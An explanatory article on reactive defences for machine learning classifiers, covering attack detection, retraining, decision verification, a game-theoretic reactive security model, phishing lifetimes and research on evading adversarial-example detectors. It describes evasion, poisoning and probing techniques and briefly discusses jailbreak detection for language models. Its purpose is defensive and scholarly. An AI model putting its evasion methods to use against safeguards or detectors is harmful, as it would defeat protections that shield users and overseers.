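# Attack detection, frequent retraining and decision verification as reactive defences for machine learning models

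## What reactive defences are and what they defend against

A reactive defence is a response to attacks that have already happened. The operators of a machine learning model notice that someone is evading it, check which of its decisions were wrong, and change the model so the same attack stops working. The practice developed around spam filters and malware detectors, and operators of language models now apply it to their systems' safeguards. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the first decade of research on attacks against machine learning, lists three reactive defences: timely detection of attacks, frequent retraining, and verification of the model's decisions against its training data and the true labels.

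### Classifiers, features and the decision boundary

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate. It works from features, which are measured properties of the input: whether an email contains a certain word, say, or how many links it has. The designer gives a learning algorithm a set of examples whose classes are known, and the algorithm looks for a rule that separates them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the simplest such rule as

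f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

where x is the list of feature values, w a list of weights (one for each feature) and b a constant. If the sum is zero or more, the input goes into one class, here "attack"; if it is negative, the input goes into the other. The points where the sum is exactly zero form the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the answer changes. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface, whose tilt depends on w and whose position depends on b. Neural networks draw curved boundaries, but an input still falls on one side or the other.

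Suppose a small spam filter gives the word "cheap" a weight of 2, "pills" 1.5 and "meeting" −2, with b = −3. The filter flags any email whose word weights add up to at least 3, its decision threshold. An email containing "cheap" and "pills" but not "meeting" scores 3.5, so the filter flags it.

A classifier can flag a legitimate input (a false positive) or let an attack through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging an input usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

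Training relies on stationarity, the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Attackers have an incentive to violate this assumption, and they can do so at different points.

### Evasion, poisoning and probing

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A spammer can evade the three-word filter by writing "che4p" for "cheap". The misspelling has no weight, so the score drops to 1.5 and the email passes. Keeping "cheap pills" and adding "meeting" also lowers the score to 1.5. Human readers still understand both messages. In general, the attacker looks for the altered input that the model misclassifies most confidently, within some limit on how much the original may change.

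That limit matters because the altered attack still has to work. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) give the example of Slowloris in *SoK*, a review of attacks on network intrusion detectors. Slowloris ties up a web server by holding many connections open, with 20 to 30 seconds between packets. If the server closes any connection after 30 seconds without a packet, the attacker can shift the gaps to between 22 and 28 seconds and still do harm. Gaps of up to 32 seconds might fool the detector too, but the server would close the connection first.

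Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker puts harmful examples or labels into the training data. For instance, a spammer can send spam that contains many ordinary business words. Once trained on these messages, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks, including this one, to between 2006 and 2010.

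Probing means sending a model many queries to learn how it decides. It does little damage by itself, but it helps an attacker prepare to evade the model. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe an attacker who submits crafted samples, notes which ones the system accepts, and generates further attacks from those. An attacker can also train a substitute model on the answers and develop evasions against it, many of which will also work against the original. Defenders can hardly forbid probing, since it needs only ordinary user access, but they can limit what it reveals. A service that returns a confidence score with each answer reveals a lot, whereas the attacker of an intrusion detector, as Vitorino and colleagues point out, learns only whether a complete attack got through.

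The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies attacks in a similar way. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates evasion from poisoning and lists model extraction, the copying of a model, among attacks on privacy. For generative models it adds prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model contains the attacker's instructions. Some terms still vary between papers. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a review, uses "exploratory" only for attacks on a model's privacy, while Sethi and colleagues use it for probing together with the evasion that follows.

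### An invented example

A hypothetical filter judges 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. One day attackers find a new trick, and 400 of the 1,000 get through.

Those 400 are false negatives, and the filter now catches only 60 per cent of attacks. Yet its overall accuracy would be 99.96 per cent if it made no other mistakes. It passed the missed attacks along with 999,000 legitimate items, so only about one in every 2,500 passed items is an attack, and someone reading a few dozen at random is unlikely to find one. The filter misses another 400 attacks each day, or 4,000 in ten days, so the harm grows with the reaction time, the period from the first use of a new attack to the deployment of a change that stops it.

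### The three reactive defences

Timely detection means learning early that a new attack exists. To do this, Biggio and Roli recommend that defenders collaborate and use honeypots, online services that their owners deliberately leave vulnerable to collect new spam and malware.

Retraining fits the classifier again on data that include the new attacks. In the three-word filter, "che4p" might receive a weight of 2, and the misspelled email would score 3.5 again. Biggio and Roli also mention adding new features and detectors, and they advise automating part of the work with tools that signal when incoming data have drifted from the training data.

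Frequent retraining may also spoil attacks that nobody has noticed. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attackers tune their changes closely to a model's weights, so the changes no longer line up with the decision boundary once retraining shifts those weights. It argues that if the model is retrained often, carefully crafted changes achieve little more than random noise. This is plausible for finely tuned changes, but less so for putting a whole spam message into a picture, which works against any filter that reads only text, however often its owner retrains it.

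Biggio and Roli describe decision verification as checking that the classifier's decisions are consistent with the training data and with the ground truth, meaning the true class of each input. The defender usually learns the ground truth late and after some effort, when a user complains or an analyst takes a suspicious program apart. Comparing decisions with the training data is easier. If a spam filter passed an email whose most similar training examples are all spam, or one unlike any training example, somebody should look at it again. This comparison can only raise a suspicion, because the training data may be older than the attack, so the defender still needs the true label to tell whether the decision was wrong.

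Verification in practice means finding the mistakes and using them to correct the boundary. If an analyst finds 50 of the 400 missed attacks, the filter will still handle new traffic the same way until someone moves the threshold or adds the 50 items, correctly labelled, to the next training set. Biggio and Roli assign the checking to domain experts but leave open how to organise people for it. This is a large gap, because a filter of this size makes far more decisions than any team can read.

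### Reactive and proactive defence

Proactive defences address attacks that have not happened yet. The designer imagines an attacker, simulates the attacks and fixes the weaknesses they reveal before the model is deployed. Biggio and Roli divide these defences into security by design, which must work even if the attacker knows everything about the system, and security by obscurity, which withholds information, for instance by adding randomness to the model's answers.

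Attack detection can be either a reactive or a proactive defence. As a reactive defence, it alerts people to a new attack in live traffic so that they can respond. As a proactive defence, it is built into the system beforehand to reject inputs that lie far from all the training data or to spot queries from someone probing the model. The same detector may well serve both purposes, by blocking an input and recording it for the engineers who later retrain the model.

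Reactive detectors are still necessary when a model has a built-in one. Biggio and Roli report a test on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, in which the classifier rejected images that lay too far from its training examples. The rejection helped only against small changes to the images, and it caused some additional errors when nobody was attacking. After larger changes, the features that the network computed from an attack image were indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker wanted it to be mistaken for.

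Sethi and colleagues compare proactive security to thickening the walls of a vault, which raises the effort an attacker needs, and reactive security to installing an alarm, which cuts the time needed to detect a theft and put things right. They also show how proactive security can make reactive security harder. A boundary drawn tightly around the legitimate data is hard to evade, but an attacker who manages it must have produced inputs that look almost exactly like legitimate ones, which the defender will then struggle to detect or retrain against. Their remedy is to hide from attackers how important some features are, even though the resulting model may be easier to evade at first. They illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset of two features, which shows how the conflict can arise but not how often it does.

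Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) argue in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* that proactive and reactive defences complement each other. Proactive defences slow down each round of the contest, and reactive defences deal with whatever the designer failed to foresee. However fast it is, a reactive defence cannot prevent an attack of a kind never seen before. In the invented example, some attacks will have got through before anyone can know of the trick. Biggio and Roli nevertheless think that reacting may work better than a purely proactive approach in some applications.

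Some papers use "reactive" in a different sense, which can mislead readers who compare them. Vitorino and colleagues call a defence reactive if it operates while the model is in use, by cleaning inputs or screening outputs, and proactive if it operates during training. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, defines reactive defences as those that leave the model unchanged, which would exclude retraining. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) still uses the term for responses to known attacks, but counts most research on image classifiers as reactive because it defends against small, bounded changes to an image, which are already a well-known threat. By that reasoning, much of what Biggio and Roli call proactive defence would count as reactive.

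### The whole cycle

Roli and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and designer as a loop. The attacker analyses the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and develops a countermeasure, such as retraining the model or adding features, and the attacker starts again. The designer's half of the loop has six steps.

1. Detect the attack. User complaints rise, or a honeypot catches a sample. The operator of the invented filter now knows that something is getting through, though not that it amounts to 400 items a day.
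2. Check the decisions. Experts label some of the items that the filter passed, find a few of the missed attacks and estimate how many more there are.
3. Move the boundary. A new threshold needs no retraining and can take effect at once. In the three-word filter, lowering it from 3 to 1.5 catches both of the spammer's tricks, along with every pharmacist who writes about pills. In the invented example, a shift that flags an extra 0.1 per cent of legitimate items adds 999 false positives a day, to stop at most 400 attacks.
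4. Retrain the model. With the new attacks among its examples, the learning algorithm can tilt or bend the boundary around them, where a new threshold only slides it.
5. Change the features. If an attack has the same feature values as a legitimate input, no learning algorithm can tell the two apart. When spammers moved their text into images, filter designers had to start measuring the images.
6. Guard the data. Some of the fresh examples come from the attackers themselves, who may have written them with the next retraining in mind. Roli and colleagues showed that a face recogniser which updates itself from the faces it accepts can gradually learn an impostor's face. This protection therefore has to be in place before any retraining begins.

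## When reacting to past attacks is enough

Before relying on reactive defences, a defender should check that the organisation can bear the harm done before a fix is ready, that somebody will notice the attacks, that the defences can change quickly and cheaply, and that attackers will keep using a trick for much longer than the fix takes.

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that under certain conditions a defender who only reacts does almost as well, over many attacks, as one who knew the whole system beforehand. This contrasts with the usual view among security experts that preparing for attacks is better than reacting to them. The paper models a company's head of security, who has to divide a budget among many weak points, so its result should be applied to a classifier with some care. The model also leaves out the time a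 fix takes, which has to be calculated separately.

### The attack graph and the budget

Barth and colleagues model the system as a graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path that begins at a fixed starting point. The attacker collects a reward for every state on the path, perhaps a small one for the web server and a large one for the database of credit card numbers behind it.

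The defender divides a budget B among the edges. If edge e receives d(e), an attacker who uses it pays d(e)/w(e), where w(e) is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The attacker's profit is total rewards minus total costs. Spending makes an edge more expensive to use but never closes it, and the defender hopes the attacker will eventually prefer to do something else.

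In each round of this repeated game, the defender commits to a division of the budget, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are. The defender never learns the rewards and knows nothing about edges that nobody has attacked yet.

The reactive defender gradually moves budget towards the edges that attackers use. Each known edge receives a share proportional to

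β^(−n(e)/w(e))

where n(e) is the number of attacks so far that used the edge and β is a number between 0 and 1. A very small β sends nearly the whole budget to whichever edge leads the count, and a β close to 1 hardly moves it. Barth and colleagues set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln|E|/(t + 1))) after t attacks, where |E| is the number of edges seen so far. As attacks accumulate, β rises towards 1 and any single attack matters less.

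Suppose two edges each have w = 1. After three attacks on one and one on the other, β is about 0.66 and the budget splits 70 to 30. After 30 attacks on one and 10 on the other, it splits 97 to 3. A defender who instead put the whole budget on the most recently attacked edge would do very badly, because an attacker who can see the budget would use the other, undefended edge each time.

### How close reaction comes to foresight

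Barth and colleagues compare this rule with every fixed defence, including the one that, looking back over the whole series of attacks, would have cost the attacker most. They prove that the attacker's average profit per attack is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B·√(ln|E| / 2T) + B·(ln|E| + mean(1/w)) / T

where T is the number of attacks, |E| the number of edges in the whole graph and mean(1/w) the average of 1/w over those edges. The proof needs every w to be at least 1.

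With ten edges and w = 1 throughout, the bound is about 0.67B after 10 attacks, 0.14B after 100 and 0.037B after 1,000. No defence can impose a cost of more than B on an attack in this case, so the guarantee is weak after ten attacks but strong after a thousand. The attacker's total extra profit may still grow, from 6.7B to 14B to 37B, but more slowly than the number of attacks. Adding edges raises the bound slowly, because the formula uses only the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 edges, the bound after 100 attacks is 0.27B, less than twice the figure for ten edges.

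The defender can ignore the attacker's aims because a given path earns the same reward whichever defence is in place. The rewards therefore cancel in a comparison of the two profits, leaving only the costs. Choosing where to put the budget then becomes a standard problem in online learning, the study of algorithms that make repeated decisions and learn from the results. Not knowing the edges beforehand adds at most B·mean(1/w)/T to the average, since each edge can surprise the defender only once.

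No reactive rule can do much better in general. Barth and colleagues imagine an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between two edges. Past attacks don't help predict the next one, so a reactive defender can charge the attacker only half the budget on average. A defender who knew all the tosses in advance would put the whole budget on the edge that comes up more often and gain an advantage that grows with √T.

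They also prove a version for attackers who care about return on attack, the ratio of rewards to costs. This guarantee takes longer to become useful. With ten edges, w = 1 and only one edge leading out of the starting point, their formula requires about 780 attacks to ensure that the attacker earns no more than twice the return available against the best fixed defence, and about 23,500 to ensure that the attacker earns no more than 10 per cent above it. These are worst-case figures, and a defender may well do better sooner. The invented filter meets 23,500 attacks in under a month, but a bank that suffers two break-ins a year will never reach that number.

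### When reaction does better

A fixed defence has to assume something about what attackers want. Barth and colleagues illustrate what happens without such an assumption using a star-shaped graph, in which equally hard-to-defend edges lead from the starting point to separate targets and only one target is worth anything. With ten targets, a proactive defender who cannot tell them apart splits its budget B equally, putting B/10 on each edge. An informed defender would put all of B on the edge to the valuable target. The attacker therefore spends B/10 instead of B to reach it, which makes the attacker's return ten times as high, and with a hundred targets it would be a hundred times as high.

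The reactive defender has not allocated any budget to any edge when the first attack comes, so it loses that round completely. It then moves its whole budget to the edge that the attacker used, and every later attack on the target costs the attacker B.

The example somewhat favours reactive defence, since most organisations have some idea of what is worth stealing. But defenders often know more about their weaknesses than about which ones attackers will exploit. Barth and colleagues describe a software company whose own testing finds five equally serious flaws. A proactive defender would give all five the same attention, even if attackers are exploiting only one.

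### Attacks that allow no second round

Barth and colleagues state two conditions for their result: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender sees past attacks, for example through an intrusion detection system.

The condition about catastrophe is the most serious limit on reactive defence. The theorem bounds an average over many rounds, and it allows the first attack on every edge to cost the attacker nothing. A company can usually survive the theft of some credit card numbers and learn from it, but a company destroyed by one attack has no later round in which to use what it learned. Barth and colleagues therefore recommend reaction only for the parts of an organisation where such losses cannot happen.

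For a classifier, the expected loss before a fix is the number of missed attacks per day, times the reaction time in days, times the average harm per attack. Suppose the invented filter misses 2,800 attacks in the seven days it takes to react. If each wastes 50 cents' worth of somebody's time, the loss is $1,400. If instead one in a thousand leads to a fraud of $1 million, the expected loss is $2.8 million. The detection rate and reaction time are the same in both cases, so an operator can't judge from them whether reacting is enough without also knowing how much harm the worst missed attacks could do. For the same reason, catastrophic misuse of a language model calls for defences that work the first time.

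Some harm also continues after the fix. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a phishing kit, rented to criminals, that relays a victim's login to the real website and copies the session cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in. The thief can keep using the account after a password change unless somebody also revokes the session. Retraining an email filter does not help these victims. But Microsoft can remove messages from mailboxes after delivery when it learns they are malicious, so a late reaction still protects people who have not opened them.

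### From budgets to classifiers

One can apply the model to a classifier by treating each edge as a kind of trick, such as misspelling words or putting text into a picture. The budget is then whichever resource is scarce, whether analysts' hours, engineers' time, or the number of false positives that users will tolerate.

Barth and colleagues' model fits machine learning well in some respects. They let the attacker see the defence and choose any series of attacks, even an irrational one, which is harsher than many tests of classifiers. They also show that several uncoordinated attackers are mathematically equivalent to one attacker who chooses at random, which is relevant to spam filters because they face a great many senders.

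The model's treatment of costs fits retraining less well, because it assumes that each extra unit of the defender's budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that a software patch behaves differently, since it has no effect until it is complete and then closes one hole. Retraining is more like a patch. Once the three-word filter has learned a high enough weight for "che4p", the spelling stops working, which is better for the defender than slightly raising the attacker's cost. But the spammer can type "ch3ap" instead with no extra effort.

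The theorem is also much less reassuring when an attacker can easily produce endless variations. If the attacker never uses the same edge twice, the reactive defender's budget is always on edges from earlier attacks and adds no cost to the current one. The best fixed defence has to spread its budget B over T edges, so it adds a cost of only B/T per attack. The two results are close, so the theorem still holds, but they are close because both defences have failed. The operator can address this by defining edges more broadly. For example, a feature that responds to misspelling in general lets the filter learn thousands of variations as one trick.

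Moving the budget freely is also difficult. An operator can change a threshold in minutes, but a new feature may take months to engineer, and a better defence against one trick may cause false positives that frustrate users.

The model differs most from practice in what the defender can observe. In the model, the defender learns the path of every attack as soon as it is over. A real filter does not record a missed attack as an attack, and the true label arrives late or never. Finding only some of the missed attacks may be enough if they are typical of the rest, because the defender can still use the counts to identify the right tricks. But a trick that analysts find hard to recognise will have a low count and receive little attention, however often attackers use it.

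### Reaction time

In the invented example 400 attacks get through each day, so a reaction that takes 7 days lets 2,800 through. More generally, if attackers use a trick at a steady rate for L days and the reaction takes R days, the fix can stop at most

1 − R/L

of its uses, or none if R is as long as L. With L = 30 and R = 7 the figure is 77 per cent, or 9,200 of 12,000 attacks. With L = 7 it is zero. The real share will be lower if the fix is imperfect or if attackers use the trick most heavily at the start.

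Reacting faster therefore helps only if the reaction time, R, becomes shorter than the time attackers keep using the trick, L. If L is 7 days, cutting R from 20 days to 10 stops no attacks, but cutting it from 7 days to 1 stops 2,400 of the 2,800.

L is how long attackers would have kept using the trick if nobody had fixed it. In practice, they often move on because of the fix. If finding a new trick takes them G days, they have a working one for R out of every R + G days. With G = 7, that is half the time when R = 7 and one day in eight when R = 1. If they can find a replacement immediately, they always have a working trick, and reacting faster only forces them to change tricks more often.

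Sethi and colleagues use δ_P for the effort an attacker must make against a proactive defence, and δ_R, which reactive defences should reduce, for the time a defender takes to detect the damage and retrain. They argue that defenders should measure this recovery time as well as accuracy.

A defender may be unable to recover using the existing features. Sethi and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no features, in which the legitimate training example has both, the malicious one has neither, and the filter accepts anything with at least one. An attacker can get past the filter with the first feature alone, the second alone, or both. If the attack has only one feature, the defender can retrain the filter to require the other. If it has both, it is identical to the legitimate example and no retraining can separate them, which Sethi and colleagues call data nullification. If the attacker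 picks one of the three options at random, the defender can recover in two cases out of three.

Under a strict filter, a successful attack is more likely to cause data nullification. With ten yes-or-no features, a filter that requires all ten to match legitimate data accepts only one of the 1,024 possible inputs, an exact copy of that data. A filter that checks a single feature accepts 512 inputs, of which only one is an exact copy. The strict filter has a high δ_P and, once someone evades it, a δ_R that lasts until engineers find a new feature. Sethi and colleagues assume random guessing in this calculation, but a systematic attacker would need far fewer tries against some filters.

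### How quickly attackers change their methods

Phishing is the most measured case, because researchers can check whether a fraudulent website still responds. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, visiting each one every 30 minutes after the industry had reported it. Half the sites were down within 5.5 hours, but some lasted for weeks, which raised the mean to 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed 18 per cent of the addresses. It took 4.5 days on average to list them, by which time 84 per cent of sites were already down. Its median delay was 5.8 hours, about as long as the median site lasted.

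Because the lifetimes are so uneven, the choice of average matters. A one-day reaction would come too late for more than half of these sites, but it could still prevent at least 56 per cent of the total hours that phishing pages were online, because the long-lived sites account for most of that time.

Hours online are only a rough guide to harm, since many victims click early. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, tracked victims' visits and found an average of 21 hours between the first and the last. Detection came nine hours after the first visit, and the response took another seven hours. If the visits had been evenly spread, responding 16 hours after the first one could have prevented 24 per cent of them. Lee and colleagues caution that this study covered only phishing aimed at PayPal.

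Other scams last long enough for a slow reaction to be worthwhile. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined 5,854 web domains from fraudulent text messages and found a median lifetime of 118 days. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to list domains that criminals had registered for phishing. A defence that took 16.3 days to react could still block a domain for 86 per cent of a 118-day lifetime.

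Defenders may have less and less time to react. According to Akamai's *State of the Internet Report*, the average lifespan of a phishing attack fell from 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 22 days in the second quarter of 2026. Akamai sells protection against such attacks and used its own data. Its figures are also far longer than those of Lee and colleagues, who timed individual addresses, so the decline is more informative than the lifespans themselves.

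How long a trick lasts depends on what the filter looks at. The Tycoon2FA kit often used a subdomain, the first part of a web address, for only 24 to 72 hours, while the main domain behind it could stay registered for weeks or months. The naming style lasted longer still, changing from random strings in July 2025 to ordinary technical words such as "backend" and "mysql" by December. Microsoft thinks this change was probably meant to get past detectors that look for randomness. The kit still relayed the victim's login, which was the central step of the attack.

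| What attackers used | Lifetime | Most that a 1-day reaction could stop | Most that a 7-day reaction could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address, after a report (Lee and colleagues) | 5.5 hours (median) | none | none |
| Tycoon2FA subdomain (Microsoft) | 1 to 3 days | 0–67% | none |
| Phishing attack, mid-2026 (Akamai) | 22 days (mean) | 95% | 68% |
| Phishing attack, late 2025 (Akamai) | 48.3 days (mean) | 98% | 86% |
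| Text-message scam domain (*An Overview of 7726 User Reports*) | 118 days (median) | 99% | 94% |

The percentages apply the formula to a single trick with the lifetime shown. Judging by them, an operator who cannot react faster should probably look for features that attackers find harder to change. Security analysts know this idea as the Pyramid of Pain, which David Bianco proposed in 2013. According to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, attackers can replace an internet address or alter a file with almost no effort, but changing their techniques is much harder.

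AI makes the easy changes even easier. It also speeds up the attack itself. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* cites a Microsoft report of October 2026 that AI had cut the time hackers need to steal data and move through a network from days to minutes. In a talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026), Selena Larson of the security firm Proofpoint accepted that AI makes campaigns faster and larger but said that it often makes them clumsier and has not changed what defenders need to do. If Larson is right, the defender's main problem is a smaller G, with much the same tricks coming back sooner.

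In at least one dataset, attacks on language models have changed slowly enough for reactive defences to work. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from 2023. Without retraining, it missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Monthly retraining was enough to keep up. However, they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design prompts to evade it. Their regularly retrained detector also caught only 10 to 14 per cent of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods it had not been trained on.

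Where attackers do change quickly, defenders can shorten R by acting on a whole campaign at once. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one suspicious address, looks for others in the same campaign and writes a rule to block them all. The rules were ready a median of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, before experts at Japan's computer emergency response centre confirmed the sites as malicious. The system also found 77,391 addresses missing from the original data, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5 per cent of them. Some of the rest may have been legitimate sites.

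## Detecting attacks

A defender can look for signs of a new attack in single inputs, in sequences of queries, and in reports from outside the system. Software can check every input and query, but attacks are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the operator of the invented filter adds a detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate items. Each day it raises 900 true alarms from the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 false alarms from the 999,000 legitimate items, so only 8 per cent of its alarms are real. Checking one day's alarms at five minutes each takes about 900 hours. If the false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, there would be 999 false alarms a day and 47 per cent of alarms would be real.

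Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of attacks in the traffic, c the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. When p is as small as 0.001, f matters far more than c. Catching every attack would only raise the share of real alarms from 8 to 9 per cent if f stayed at 1 per cent.

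Finding a new trick is harder still. The filter already blocks 600 of the 1,000 attacks, so the detector has to find the other 400 among the 999,400 items the filter passed. At the original rates, it would raise 360 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 3.5 per cent of its alarms would be real. Even that figure assumes the detector works as well on the new trick as on the old ones.

The operator may be able to detect a change without checking every alarm. If false alarms varied only by chance, their number would typically move by about 100 from day to day, and an extra 360 would stand out. But weekends, holidays and mass mailings make real traffic vary much more, and tests for drift in a whole population have to allow for this.

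### Examining single inputs

Most research on single-input detectors concerns adversarial examples, which are usually images altered so slightly that people don't notice but a model misclassifies them.

Some detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Feinman and colleagues proposed one in 2017 that uses the last hidden layer of a neural network, where the network has turned pixels into more meaningful features. The detector compares the input with training examples of the class the model chose. Its score is the average of exp(−d²/σ²) over those examples, where d is the distance to an example and σ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The detector flags an input with a low score because few of those examples are close to it.

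This method needs no examples of attacks, so it can in principle detect new ones. It also flags new kinds of legitimate input, and it misses attacks whose features match those of legitimate data, as happened with the iCub robot. The defender has to keep the training examples and compare each input with many of them. Conformal scores develop the same idea by ranking an input against past examples of its class.

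A defender can also make a simplified copy of an input and compare the model's answers on the two. A blurred picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but the blurring may remove a small crafted change. A similar method works for text. The three-word filter gives "che4p pills" a score of 1.5. If software replaces digits with the letters they resemble, the copy reads "cheap pills" and scores 3.5, and the gap between the scores is suspicious. But if the spammer adds "meeting" to "cheap pills", there are no digits to replace, so both versions score 1.5 and the defender misses the attack. The defender also has to run the model again for each copy.

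Finally, the defender can train a separate model to tell attacks from legitimate inputs, like the classifiers that guard language models. Such a detector can find patterns that no designer thought of, but it needs examples of attacks and may learn only what those examples have in common. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the inner layers of an image classifier. The detector caught 99 per cent of adversarial examples made with simple methods. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it on a stronger method, it caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of legitimate images. In the invented example, that rate would mean almost 280,000 false alarms a day.

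### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacker in that test was not trying to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner also wanted to know what happens when an attacker does try, so they tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker with different amounts of knowledge. The first did not know that a detector existed. The second knew how the defender had built the detector but did not have the trained version, so practised on a substitute. The third knew everything about the detector, including its parameters.

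The attacks all looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the model choose a particular wrong class. For the best-informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner added the detector's verdict to the search, so that it looked for images that would fool the model and the detector together. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. These are their results for six of the detectors:

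| What the detector does | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows everything about it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "attack" class to the model | Catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% means 40% false positives | Always succeeds on MNIST, with 10% more change to the image |
| Reads the model's inner layers with a second network | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds with 34% more change, still invisible |
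| Measures distance from the training data | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST with 86% more change, which people begin to notice |
| Switches off random parts of the network and compares the answers | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with 80% more change on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Undoes 80% of the attacks that only just fool the model | Succeeds with no more change |
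| Applies a statistical test to whole sets of images | Misses attacks even in sets of 100 (MNIST) or 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | No need to adapt |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against the best-informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. Hiding the detector's details didn't help much either. An attacker who practised on a substitute succeeded 98 per cent of the time against the detector with an extra "attack" class.

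The distance-based detector failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each altered photograph with its original and found that the altered one scored better 80 per cent of the time, because the attack had moved it closer to typical examples of the wrong class than the original was to typical examples of the right one.

Another detector worked on MNIST largely because the digits have blank borders, where the attack left faint marks. An attacker can easily avoid changing the borders, and photographs don't have blank borders. An operator whose detector performs well should therefore find out what it responds to before relying on it.

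A weak test can make a detector look more effective than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector that switches off random parts of the network, it still caught 60 per cent of the attacks. They then found that their search had used a poor measure of success, and with a better one, 98 per cent of attacks got through. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, because the attacker had to change the images much more. It also needs a lot of computation, as they ran the network 30 times on each input.

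These tests used small images and changes too small to notice. Someone attacking a spam filter or an intrusion detector has less freedom in some ways, because the attack still has to work, as the Slowloris example showed. But the attacker usually does not need to keep the change invisible, so it is hard to say whether these attacks are easier to detect.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

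Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computing time is unlimited. Many researchers had turned to detection because it looked easier, after failing to make models classify these examples correctly.

Tramèr considers a detector that can either assign a class to an input or reject it. The detector is robust for an image x up to a distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version of x within that distance. One can turn any detector that is robust up to ε into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to ε/2.

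1. Run the detector. If it accepts the altered image, return the class it names.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and return the class it names for that one. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose ε is 8 and the attacker has moved x by 4. If the detector accepts the altered image, its answer is right by assumption. If it rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within 4 of it. This always turns up an image the detector accepts, because x itself is in range. Any image found this way is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from x, and the detector never accepts an image within that distance and gives it the wrong class, so the classifier's answer is right in this case too.

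The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε, although this detector may reject more unaltered images.

The proof gives researchers a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr used it to check 14 published detectors. One, by Miller and colleagues, was reportedly robust on 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 images up to a distance of 2.9. That would make it possible to build a classifier robust on 75 per cent of them up to half that distance, 1.45, but the best classifier at the time managed only 30 per cent. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, a method by Xu and colleagues that compares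 a model's answers on an image and on simplified copies. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks not designed to evade them, which probably explains the good results.

The theorem does not account for computing time. The search in step 2 would take far too long with a real neural network, so a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier does. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether one does, but thinks this possibility is unlikely to help much, because robust classifiers currently seem to be limited by a shortage of training data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, existing methods can already make a model robust on all of its training images, but it remains much less robust on new ones.

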